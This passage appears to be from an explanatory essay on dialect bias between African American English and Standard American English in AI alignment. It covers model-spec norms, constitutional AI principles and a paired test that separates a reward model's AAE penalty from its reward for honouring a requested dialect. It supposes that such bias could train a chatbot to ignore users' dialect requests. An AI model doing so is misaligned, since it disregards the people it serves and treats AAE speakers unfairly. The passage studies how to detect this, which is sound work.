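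Under the revised Spec, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms, which could favour either SAE or AAE. The norm for a covering letter is probably SAE, and many AAE speakers would follow it themselves. In a message to a friend who speaks AAE, the norm is AAE, and an SAE draft would sound cold. A labeller or model that treats SAE as the norm everywhere would misapply the rule in the second case.

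The choice of dialect is easier when the user explicitly asks for one. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow by the company's idea of the social good, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality". By the same reasoning, a user who asks for AAE or SAE should normally get it.

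Anthropic's best-known method, constitutional AI, uses AI feedback guided by written principles. Coyne observes that the designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles, while the model interprets the words based on its pretraining. Suppose a principle tells the model to choose the more respectful answer. Even if the designers had nothing against AAE, the model may have learned to rate it as less respectful. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles, but a model still applies them. A principle that mentions dialect explicitly would leave less to the model's associations, but developers would have to test the wording, because naming the dialect made some model judges more biased.

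Developers could check whether a reward model respects users' choices with very little data. Take an AAE answer and an SAE answer with the same content, and score both after a request for AAE and again after a request for SAE. Let *m* be the points an answer gains for being in the requested dialect, and *k* the penalty for AAE. The AAE answer's lead is then

$$m-k\ \text{ after a request for AAE},\qquad -m-k\ \text{ after a request for SAE}$$

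Adding the two leads gives −2*k*, so the test measures the penalty separately from the reward for doing as the user asked. If the penalty *k* is larger than the reward *m*, the reward model scores the SAE answer higher even when the user has asked for AAE, and training a chatbot on those scores would teach it to ignore the request.
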